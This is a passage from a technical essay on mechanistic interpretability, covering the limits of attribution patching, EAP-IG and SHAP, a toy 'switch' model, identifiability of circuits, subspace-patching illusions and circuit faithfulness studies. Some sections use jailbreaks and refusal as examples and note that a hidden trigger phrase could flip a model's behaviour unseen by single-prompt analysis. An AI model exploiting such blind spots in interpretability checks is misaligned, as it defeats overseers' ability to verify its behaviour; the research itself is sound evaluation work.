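- Attribution patching uses the slope at $h = 1$, which is 2, so it gives 2.
- EAP-IG, with many blends, averages the slope $2h = 2x^2$ over equally spaced values of $x$, so it gives ⅔.
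- Integrated Gradients on the activation itself averages $2h$ over equally spaced values of $h$, so it gives 1.

EAP-IG gets the wrong total because equal steps in the embedding aren't equal steps in the activation. So it isn't complete here, even though the score depends on only one activation. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover EAP-IG.

The proof's construction still works. Adding the term $1.9\max(0, 0.5 - h)$ to the score leaves it unchanged near the clean value, because the term is zero whenever $h$ is at least 0.5. But the term changes the average slope along the path, and the EAP-IG score drops from 0.67 to −0.68. Changing the coefficient can give any other EAP-IG score. So nobody can tell from the EAP-IG score alone how the network responds to small changes in $h$, provided that some of the blends take $h$ outside the neighbourhood in question.

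The new EAP-IG score is also wrong about the full replacement. The real patching effect is now 0.05, so even the score's sign is wrong.

Connections that leave the embeddings are a special case. Embeddings move in a straight line by construction, so the scores of all the connections leaving a word's embedding add up to that word's ordinary Integrated Gradients score. With enough blends, these totals are complete and linear, so the theorem covers them directly.

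Zhang and Wang also test a version that moves one attention head at a time in a straight line to its patched value while everything else stays at its original value. If the score is smooth, the average slope times the distance equals the real patching effect by basic calculus, so this version is a slower way of patching. Its error should vanish with enough steps, but it did not in their experiments. For Pythia-410M on the name task, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.8% with about forty steps' worth of computation. Something other than the number of steps must explain most of the error, perhaps a mismatch between what the two procedures measure.

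### When activations can serve as features

A complete method splits up the total change in the output, so it has to count each part of that change once. Inside a network, one component can feed another, so adding up their separate effects can count the same change twice. Suppose $h_2$ copies $h_1$ and the output copies $h_2$. If both go from 1 to 0, the output falls by 1, but patching either one alone also lowers it by 1. The effects sum to 2 because the same change passes through both.

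To avoid double counting, the activations must form a full cross-section of the network, so that every route from input to output passes through exactly one of them. In a transformer, if the features are the outputs of one layer's heads, the residual stream entering that layer must also count as a feature, because it carries earlier information past the heads.

With such a cross-section, we can apply Integrated Gradients by moving all the activations together from $h'$ to $h$, or SHAP by averaging over the orders in which they switch. The proofs that these methods are complete and linear hold for any suitable function, so they hold for $M$. For the max of two activations that are both 1, SHAP attributes ½ to each, and the two attributions sum to the output. Integrated Gradients isn't defined there, because the path runs along the line $h_1 = h_2$, where max has no gradient.

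Each term in the SHAP formula is the difference between two patched runs. With twelve heads and the incoming stream as features, an exact calculation takes 2¹³ = 8,192 runs. Every run is a real intervention, but that is not enough to escape the theorem, which still limits what we can learn from the resulting SHAP values about small changes to a head's output.

We could learn more from all 8,192 outputs than from the averages, such as whether one head backs up another. But each head would still have one of only two values in every run, so we couldn't tell models like A and B apart.

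The theorem stops applying close to the output. After the last layer, only a normalisation step and a linear map to the logits remain. If the normalisation barely changes, $M$ is approximately linear in the activations. Dividing a component's attribution by the change in its activation then gives the slope at every value, as it does for a linear model of loan applicants.

### What the weights add

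The user in the theorem has only the attributions, so she has to consider every model in a large class. Researchers who study a network's internals have its weights, so they have only one model to consider. Assumption 2 therefore fails, and they cannot mistake the network for a different model.

This objection is sound, but it applies only to conclusions an analyst draws from the weights. A bank that trained its own model also has the weights, but that doesn't make its SHAP values more reliable. If an analyst measures a component's patching effect and concludes from it alone that strengthening the component would strengthen the behaviour, she hasn't used what she knows about the network. To benefit from having the weights, she must compute something else from them or prove something about them.

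Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do the latter in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The researchers worked out how the models do this. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. So if the numbers are 50, 45, 45 and 45, the 50 gets more than 99% of the attention, but if the others are all 49, it gets only about 53%.

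They then used this understanding to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy from their weights, trying 102 proof strategies. The table shows three of these strategies, with results averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 95.31% | about 2²⁵ |
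| Check pairs of numbers and assume the worst about the rest | 70.2% | about 2²¹ |

The proof in the middle row takes about four million times less computation than running every input. It works because the head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. For the input (10, 25, 50, 30), the proof only needs to check simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (25, 25, 50, 30). If the model is right on all of these, it must be right on the original.

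The proof that needs the least computation also uses the finding that the last number hardly affects how much attention the others get. It gives the unexplained parts of the network whichever values would do the most damage, rather than checking every combination. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation. An ordinary ablation tests only the replacement values the experimenter chose, whereas a proof must cover the worst case.

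That requirement is also the method's main weakness. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, each simplification introduced a small error. They didn't know how these errors combined, so they had to assume the worst case. The resulting bound was so far above the actual error that the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, which would make the problem worse in deeper networks.

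A guaranteed accuracy is a distribution claim, here about inputs drawn uniformly from all 16.8 million. Sampling is a better tool than the proof for estimating accuracy alone, since running a model on 10,000 random inputs would usually give its accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points. But a sample leaves some uncertainty and gives no assurance about inputs outside it. The proof leaves no uncertainty and also shows which inputs the model must get right, so it supports a universal claim about that set. Patching effects and attributions can't support such a claim without further knowledge of the network.

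Later work has extended the approach to networks with MLPs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues study one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They find that the MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. They use this to bound the error in the MLP's output for all 3,481 pairs of numbers without running each pair. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that combine permutations of four or five objects. The paper's interpretation gives tighter accuracy bounds with shorter proofs than earlier interpretations, which is good evidence that it describes the networks better.

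*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for evaluating any mechanistic explanation. Research on guarantees for circuits has also begun, including two 2026 papers that Zhang and Wang cite, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* by Hadad, Katz and Bassan and *Certified Circuits* by Anani and colleagues. But the networks in the three proof studies are tiny and each perform a single mathematical task. For a general-purpose language model, the argument from known weights is so far mostly about what an analyst could do in principle.

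### Method by method

The table gives each method's status for questions about small changes to an activation or, for the input connections, to an embedding. "By extension" means the theorem as stated doesn't cover the method, but the same proof applies to it.

| Method | Complete | Linear | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, with only the scores from one pair of prompts | No | Yes | Inside, by extension |
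| Activation patching, with new runs at the values in question | Not needed | Not needed | Outside |
| Attribution patching | No | Yes | Outside |
| EAP-IG, totals for the input embeddings | Yes | Yes | Inside |
| EAP-IG, later connections | No | Yes | Inside, by extension |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP on a full cross-section | Yes | Yes | Inside |
| RelP | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules | Undecided |
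| Proof from the weights | Not needed | Not needed | Outside |

It is also undecided whether the theorem covers circuits, because a circuit is a set of components and connections, whereas the theorem is about methods that give each feature a number. If a researcher chooses a circuit purely by its EAP-IG scores, she may leave out a component whose small changes matter. But she normally then runs the circuit and compares its output with the full model's, which measures how closely they match on the prompts she used. The theorem doesn't determine whether the result holds for other prompts.

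## What interventions on one prompt leave undetermined

Two models can respond identically to a long series of interventions on one prompt and still behave differently on the next.

### A switch that the prompt sets

Suppose a network computes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, from the prompt, along with a switch $s$ that is 0 on some prompts and 1 on others. Here are two ways the rest of the network could produce the output:

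$$M:\; y = (1-s)\,a + s\,b \qquad\qquad M':\; y = a$$

M outputs $a$ when the switch $s$ is 0 and $b$ when it is 1, while M′ always outputs $a$. For example, $a$ and $b$ could be two scores for whether to refuse a request, and $s$ could detect a phrase that makes M change from one score to the other.

Take a prompt on which $s = 0$, $a = 2$ and $b = 5$.

| Experiment | Output of M | Output of M′ |
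|---|---|---|
| Run the prompt unchanged | 2 | 2 |
| Set $a$ to 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Set $b$ to −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Set $a$ to 7 and $b$ to −3 | 7 | 7 |
| Set $s$ to 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Run another prompt with $s = 1$, $a = 2$, $b = 5$ | 5 | 2 |

When $s$ is 0, M's formula reduces to $y = a$, so no intervention on $a$ and $b$ can distinguish the two models. An analyst who tries only these interventions would conclude that $a$ produced the output and $b$ played no part. That is true of both models for this input, but for all inputs it is true only of M′.

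Intervening on $s$ does separate them, but the analyst has to suspect that some part of the network holds a switch that can take a value it doesn't have on this prompt. She could instead patch every component in turn without suspecting a switch. But patching copies values from a second prompt, and if the switch is 0 there too, patching it changes nothing. This is likely, because experimenters usually choose a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect, such as the landmark it mentions.

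The switch might also depend on two components together, say $s = s_1 s_2$, with both at 0 on this prompt. Setting only $s_1$ or only $s_2$ to 1 leaves $s$ at 0, so the analyst would have to change both at once. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

The argument has the same form as the proof of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. In both cases, two models agree on all the evidence but have different correct answers to the question, so no rule that uses only that evidence can beat guessing. The theorem is about attributions, and its two models differ even close to the input being explained, whereas the switch example uses real interventions and its models differ only when the switch is 1. The example is also less general, because it shows only that one set of experiments is too small. A single run on a prompt with $s = 1$ can distinguish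 the two models, provided $a$ and $b$ differ there.

### Three levels of causal claim

*Position* classifies causal claims about models into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An *association* claim is that two things occur together. An *intervention* claim is that changing one thing changes another. A *counterfactual* claim is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

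The paper's running example is refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations occur together with refusal? | Refusal is predictable from this layer. | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested. | Whether this is the only refusal mechanism, and whether the result holds for new jailbreaks |
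| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on this prompt. | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. For example, an activation might predict refusal only because an earlier layer influences both. Replacing the activation would then not affect whether the model refuses.

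A counterfactual claim is at the highest level, yet it concerns a single prompt. An analyst therefore needs separate evidence to generalise from one prompt to many, whatever the level of her claim.

*Position* also holds that ordinary activation patching does not compute a counterfactual. In Pearl's procedure, the analyst first infers the unobserved circumstances that explain the actual outcome, then makes the change, then works out the result with those circumstances held fixed. According to *Position*, patching performs only the second step.

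This seems too strict for a claim about a specific activation. Fixing the prompt and weights leaves no unobserved circumstances to infer, so the patched run directly shows what the output would have been. The objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful". The analyst then has to decide which activations make up the recognition and what else would have changed with them. *Position* itself lists when patching and counterfactuals coincide in transformers as a topic for research.

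In a pilot study, the same paper compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. For roughly half of the claims, the wording could imply a higher level than the method supports. Language models did most of the classification, which assigned fixed meanings to verbs such as "encodes". Researchers may use these verbs loosely, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false claims.

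### When a finding carries over to other prompts

*Transportability* is the question of when a causal finding from one population holds in another. *Position* gives the example of a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Suppose a vector makes a model more honest on one collection of prompts. To expect the same effect on another collection, we need to know how the two collections differ and whether that difference changes the vector's effect.

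The switch example shows what this takes. In M, raising $a$ by 1 raises the output by 1 when $s = 0$ and has no effect when $s = 1$. If these effects are the same in both populations, the average effect in the new one is

$$\text{effect}_{\text{new}} = \sum_{s} P_{\text{new}}(s) \times \text{effect}(s)$$

where $P_{\text{new}}(s)$ is the share of new prompts with each value of the switch. If 30% of them have $s = 1$, the average effect is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$.

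To use the formula, the analyst must know that the populations differ in $s$, know how common each value of $s$ is in the new population, and have measured the effect at both values. If all her original prompts had $s = 0$, the formula doesn't help, because she has no measurement for $s = 1$. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examines the separate question of whether a finding about one trained model holds for another.

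### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The switch example has two candidate models, but in practice there may be very many candidate explanations, even when the experimenter can test every component. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied whether mechanisms are *identifiable*, meaning that the evidence determines a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they searched for explanations of networks small enough to examine almost exhaustively.

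One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which logic gates the network uses and which neurons carry them out. A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both A and B", or as "A without B, or B without A". These give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

The researchers tried two common strategies. The first starts from the network. They enumerated its circuits, ran each one with everything else removed, and kept the 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

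The second strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. It tests for them using *causal abstraction*, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for checking whether a simple algorithm describes a network's internal workings. The test makes matching changes to the algorithm and the network, called *interchange interventions*, and checks whether the two still produce the same output.

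Suppose we think a certain neuron in a network represents the step "both A and B" in the algorithm "A or B, but not both". To test this, we run the network on a base input, (1, 1), but replace that neuron's activation with its value from a source input, (0, 1). In the algorithm, the same replacement leaves "A or B" at 1 and changes "both A and B" from 1 to 0, so the output should change from 0 to 1. If the network's output also changes from 0 to 1, the network passes for this pair. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs it passes. Two binary inputs give only 16 ordered pairs, so we can check them all. In larger networks, researchers estimate the accuracy from a random sample.

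Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms this way. Both achieved perfect accuracy, and the researchers found a total of 159 perfect ways to match the two algorithms' steps to neurons. They counted only matches that they couldn't extend to a wider range of activations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

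These networks are far smaller than any language model, and nobody can repeat the full search on a large network. Méloux and colleagues also studied a bigger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they searched only its last few layers. They found 3,209 perfect circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could be combined with any of these, so if the earlier layers contain one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

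In their experiments, simplicity didn't single out one explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. That requirement would catch some errors, but it wouldn't reveal the switch in M if every test prompt had $s = 0$, because leaving $b$ out is justified on those prompts.

The perfect circuits all gave the right answer on the XOR data, so any of them can be used to predict the network's output on such data. Which one is chosen matters for a claim about how the network computes XOR. It can also matter for predictions about inputs unlike those tested, where the circuits may disagree.

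### Patching through a pathway the model does not use

Setting an activation to a value it never normally takes can produce behaviour that no ordinary prompt would. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen even when every value comes from an ordinary prompt, if the experimenter patches only part of an activation.

Researchers often suspect that a network stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. To test a direction, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along it. If $h$ is the activation on the current prompt, $h'$ is its value on the other prompt and $v$ is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, then

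$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\big)\,v$$

Makelov and colleagues use a network with three hidden neurons. It computes $h = (x, 0, x)$ from the input $x$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third neuron carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it were nonzero.

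We now patch from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The first neuron's activation differs by 4 between the inputs, and the patch splits that difference equally between the first two neurons. The hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third neuron also gives 5. Someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that the first two neurons store the input for later use, although in a normal run neither of them carries it to the output.

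The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task of supplying the next name. They looked for a direction that represents which of the two names came first, using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction step by step until patching it has the desired effect. They searched in an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found to play no significant part in the task, and in the residual stream after the same layer.

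The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone, more than 100% means it reversed, and a negative number means it grew.

| What the experimenter patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
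| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP activation removed the effect, as we would expect if the MLP doesn't normally carry this information. In the residual stream, the effect persisted in both checks. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, Makelov and colleagues could even find a direction with a stronger effect than the original MLP direction.

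They report a similar result for facts. Patching one direction in an MLP can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappears under the same two checks. They argue that this explains an earlier finding that editing a fact in a model's weights can succeed even in layers that don't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", arguing that the patches reveal real facts about how networks represent information across many neurons. They also point out that the test of removing the disconnected part can reject a direction that the network uses. In the three-neuron network, they apply the test to the third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching 5 into 1 then raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

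This figure depends on how the vector is scaled. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues keep the shorter length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because only one direction in this hidden layer affects the output, and both vectors reduce to it. The test doesn't distinguish the two directions here at either scale, so Wu and colleagues' criticism of the toy example holds. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial in this network, since a change of coordinates would swap the two directions' roles.

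The GPT-2 evidence is stronger because it includes the whole-activation patch, which doesn't depend on splitting up the direction. Wu and colleagues object that patching the MLP direction changed the model's chosen name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They compare this with interchange accuracy of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component rarely changes the answer alone, and that three together, each with an effect this large, would do so reliably.

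The MLP result supports the claim that this intervention weakens the model's preference for the right name. But the result is misleading as evidence that the model normally uses this MLP to keep track of the names' order, and the whole-activation patch is good evidence that the model doesn't.

Makelov and colleagues define "dormant" relative to a population of prompts, so a pathway that is dormant on one population may be active on another. The switch in M is dormant on any population where it is always 0. If an analyst sets it to 1 and the output changes, she doesn't know whether any prompt would set it to 1 until she finds one that does.

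### Random prompts and the claims they support

An analyst can detect a switch she doesn't suspect by drawing prompts at random from the population her claim is about. Suppose she believes a model computes $y = a$, but the model is really M. She draws two prompts at random, runs the first with $a$ replaced by its value from the second (an interchange intervention), and checks whether the output equals the new value. If the first prompt has $s = 0$, the model passes. If it has $s = 1$, the output is still $b$, so the model fails unless $b$ happens to equal the new value.

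If the switch is on in 10% of prompts, the chance that 300 random pairs all miss it is $0.9^{300}$, or about 2 in 100 trillion. Each failure also gives her a prompt where she can look for whatever $a$ leaves out.

If there are no failures, she can calculate how common they might still be. Let $r$ be the true failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent random draws is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

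$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n = 300$ the bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 draws would contain no failures less than 5% of the time. To lower the bound to 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 draws. If one of the 300 fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation applies to 300 plain prompts or to 300 pairs in an interchange experiment, as long as the draws are independent. Three hundred prompts make 89,700 ordered pairs, but these aren't independent draws, because each prompt appears in hundreds of them. If the analyst used some prompts to search for the direction or circuit, she needs fresh ones for the test. Makelov and colleagues found that distributed alignment search can overfit when the training prompts contain only a few names, so they tested on new names and sentence templates.

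The bound holds only for the population she sampled. If the switch is on in one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of including no such prompt. The bound is still correct, since 0.01% is well below 1%. But if the model later serves users whose prompts turn the switch on 20% of the time, the failure rate could be 20%. Someone who knows the phrase that turns it on could cause a failure every time.

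Interchange interventions over many random pairs support a distribution claim: in a stated population, the network responds to a certain kind of swap as the algorithm predicts, at a stated rate. Wu and colleagues similarly say that 100% accuracy makes the algorithm a faithful explanation "under the set of interventions we perform". A perfect score also doesn't make the algorithm the only correct explanation, since both XOR algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tested achieved one.

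An interchange experiment takes more work than running the model unmodified, but it is worthwhile if the analyst wants to know how the model would respond to changes in its activations, for example because she plans to steer it.

### Whether useful prediction is enough

Some researchers accept an explanation that may not be the only correct one, so long as it is useful. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view as one reasonable response to their results. They note that Wu and colleagues relied partly on this view to defend their method, since the directions the method finds let researchers predict and control the model. *Position* discusses a recent version by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who propose judging interpretability methods by their success on measurable tasks, chosen so that success would bring researchers closer to an ultimate goal.

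*Position* objects that success on a test task is informative only if explanations that fail on the real goal would not do equally well on the task. Its example is probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal features, which can work well on one set of prompts and fail on another. In the switch example, "the model outputs $a$" predicts M perfectly on prompts with $s = 0$ and fails on the rest.

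The objection applies only when explanations that fit the evidence give different answers to the question at hand. If they all give the same answer, the analyst can use any of them. Thousands of explanations of an XOR network may give the same outputs for all four possible inputs, so any of them is enough to predict what the network does. M and M′ are only two candidates, but they give different answers about what the model does when the switch is on.

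A pragmatist can meet the objection by drawing the test prompts from the population in which she will use the explanation. Useful predictions on those prompts are then enough to support a claim about that population, whether or not the explanation correctly describes the mechanism. But developers can't sample the prompts that users will write after a model's release. To rely on earlier success for those prompts, they need reasons to think that the prompts won't activate something like the switch.

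## Experiments that test circuits on other prompts

Wang and colleagues found their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small using sentences from 15 templates. Researchers now call it "the IOI circuit", after the whole task of indirect object identification (working out who receives something). Makou and colleagues point out that using such names means assuming a model has a single stable circuit for each task. Since 2024, researchers have tested this assumption by scoring known circuits in new ways and extracting circuits from different prompts to compare them.

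### What the ablation leaves in place

A circuit's faithfulness depends on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them
- which values to substitute
- at which token positions to substitute them
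- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The substituted values affect what the circuit has to do. The means that Wang and colleagues substituted still carry information their sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. For a sentence with a different structure, that shared information might be wrong.

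An experimenter can test a circuit by restoring its components in a corrupted run, or by running the clean prompt and corrupting every connection outside the circuit. Both tests compare the output with the full model's. The second is stricter because the signal can only reach the output through the circuit, whereas in the first, the restored signal can also travel through connections outside it.

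Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI circuit and two other published circuits, and found that seemingly minor choices in how to ablate often changed the faithfulness scores significantly. For example, Wang and colleagues had described the IOI circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components. A faithfulness score is therefore a distribution claim about a set of prompts under one kind of ablation, and it may not hold for the same prompts under another.

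### A circuit for each prompt

Methods such as ACDC find one circuit for a whole set of prompts, which can hide differences between the prompts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) looked for such differences in GPT-2 small by comparing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the same sentence after swapping the first two names. The answer is "Mary" in both. The paper used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features matched the roles of the heads that Wang and colleagues found, but the circuits for the two sentences differed in some details.

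Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, made this comparison across many prompts. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit from a single run of the model, without a second prompt. It starts from the components that directly favour the correct name and works backwards, asking why each attention head attends where it does. When a head at position $d$ considers attending to position $s$, it computes a score

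$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_d)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions. The directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ and the strengths $\sigma_k$ come from the head's weights. The head attends to $s$ if this score is high compared with the scores for other positions.

Each residual stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote to it, so ACC++ can divide the score into signals, each from one component along one direction. It ranks the signals with Integrated Gradients and removes them in that order, recomputing the attention each time, until the head no longer attends to $s$. ACC++ adds the removed signals to the circuit as connections, then repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote them. On this task, the circuits in GPT-2 small averaged 154 connections among 85 components.

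The prompts combined 15 wordings with two name orders. The answer is the first name in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and the second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every prompt the model got right, then grouped circuits that used similar signals.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for each name order, and the wording of the prompt made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed more groups, which were smaller and followed the wording. So prompts that count as the same task can produce different circuits, and which differences between prompts affect the circuit depends on the model.

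GPT-2 small uses the same head, head 9 in layer 9, to copy the answer to the output whether the answer is the first or the second name. But the signals that determine where this head attends differ between the two orders and point in partly opposite directions. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When the answer comes first, that cue doesn't work, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The claim that this head copies the recipient's name may therefore hold for both orders even if an explanation of how it finds the name holds for only one.

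The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the grouping. A language model wrote them after seeing text that strongly activated each signal. In an automated check, the description fitted strongly activating text better than random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive. As Makou and colleagues observe, the study didn't run circuits from one group on the other group's prompts, so it doesn't show whether the differences affect the output.

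Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by sentence template and then by language. The circuits had largely the same components across languages, but some signals were specific to one language.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *attribution graphs*, introduced in 2025, also describe one prompt at a time. They trace the computation in a stand-in for the original model, in which a transcoder replaces the MLPs. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using features that are mostly inactive on any given prompt. For the prompt they want to explain, the researchers hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run and add a correction for the transcoder's errors, so the stand-in gives the same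 output as the original on that prompt.

With the attention fixed, each feature affects later ones in proportion to its activation, so the researchers can draw a graph with weighted connections. To check a graph, they suppress some of its features in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The graph is specific to its prompt because the attention patterns and transcoder errors it holds fixed would differ on another prompt. It also omits features that are inactive on the prompt. If the model M from the previous section had a feature for its switch $s$, a graph for a prompt with $s = 0$ would show $a$ reaching the output but would omit the switch feature. Suppressing the features in the graph wouldn't reveal the switch either, because it is already off. Anthropic's researchers presented their examples as evidence that certain mechanisms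 exist on certain prompts, and said they couldn't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

### Circuits and accuracy in addition

If a model uses different circuits for different parts of a task, it may also be more accurate on some parts than on others. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this idea on Gemma-2-2B. Sun divided the task of adding two numbers into 64 subtasks, according to whether each number had one digit, two digits and so on up to eight. For each subtask, every connection $e$ in the model got a score

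$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

where $L$ measures performance on problem $x$ with answer $y$, and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with that connection ablated. A connection's score is therefore the average change in performance when it alone is removed. Sun then ranked the model's 79,000 or so connections by score and compared the rankings for different subtasks.

The subtasks form about five groups if they count as similar when their rankings have a correlation of at least 0.6. Problems with the longer number first are in a different group from problems with the longer number second, although the order doesn't change the sum. Reversing the lengths of the two numbers also sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, measured on 1,000 problems per subtask.

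The number of groups depends on the cut-off. At a correlation of 0.4 there is only one group, and close to 1 each subtask forms its own group. However, a map of the subtasks that used no cut-off showed similar groups. The scores come from removing one connection at a time, so they may miss connections that can substitute for each other. Sun describes the association between circuits and accuracy as a potential causal link, but did not test whether a circuit from one group works on another. You can also find the gap in accuracy without looking for circuits, by running the model on both kinds of problem.

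### Seventy-five circuits for two simple tasks

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. Each prompt consisted of five words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model had to supply the target. This task needs the same copying rule whatever the words are. The words in each prompt came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control sample in which common words appeared more often.

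The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted three circuits from each model in each of the five conditions, using fresh prompts each time, for a total of 75 circuits.

The circuits' structure suggested some specialisation by word frequency. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were larger. Circuits from the same frequency band also shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band had on average 38.5% of their combined connections in common, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Most of the variation between circuits was therefore present even within a single band.

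To test for specialisation, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that ACDC had selected in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They then added the connections that it had selected in only one condition, and measured how much these improved accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, the extra connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others. The second figure is 97% of the first, a ratio they call *transfer efficiency*. Specialised connections would have a much lower ratio, because they would help mainly on their own band. Pythia-70M had the lowest ratio of the five models, at 81%.

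The universal core alone was often inadequate, recovering only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But the connections that ACDC selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all four models above 70 million parameters. Makou and colleagues exclude Pythia-70M from this result because the full model gets only 30% to 67% of the prompts right.

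A likely reason is that the models have several routes for the same information. Suppose two heads both carry the copied word to the output. ACDC can remove one of them with little effect, but then has to keep the other. Small differences between sets of prompts may determine which one it removes. The resulting circuits will then have different connections, although the model does the same thing in both cases.

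Activation swaps support this explanation. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from another prompt, and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's target word. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This test doesn't depend on the circuits that ACDC found.

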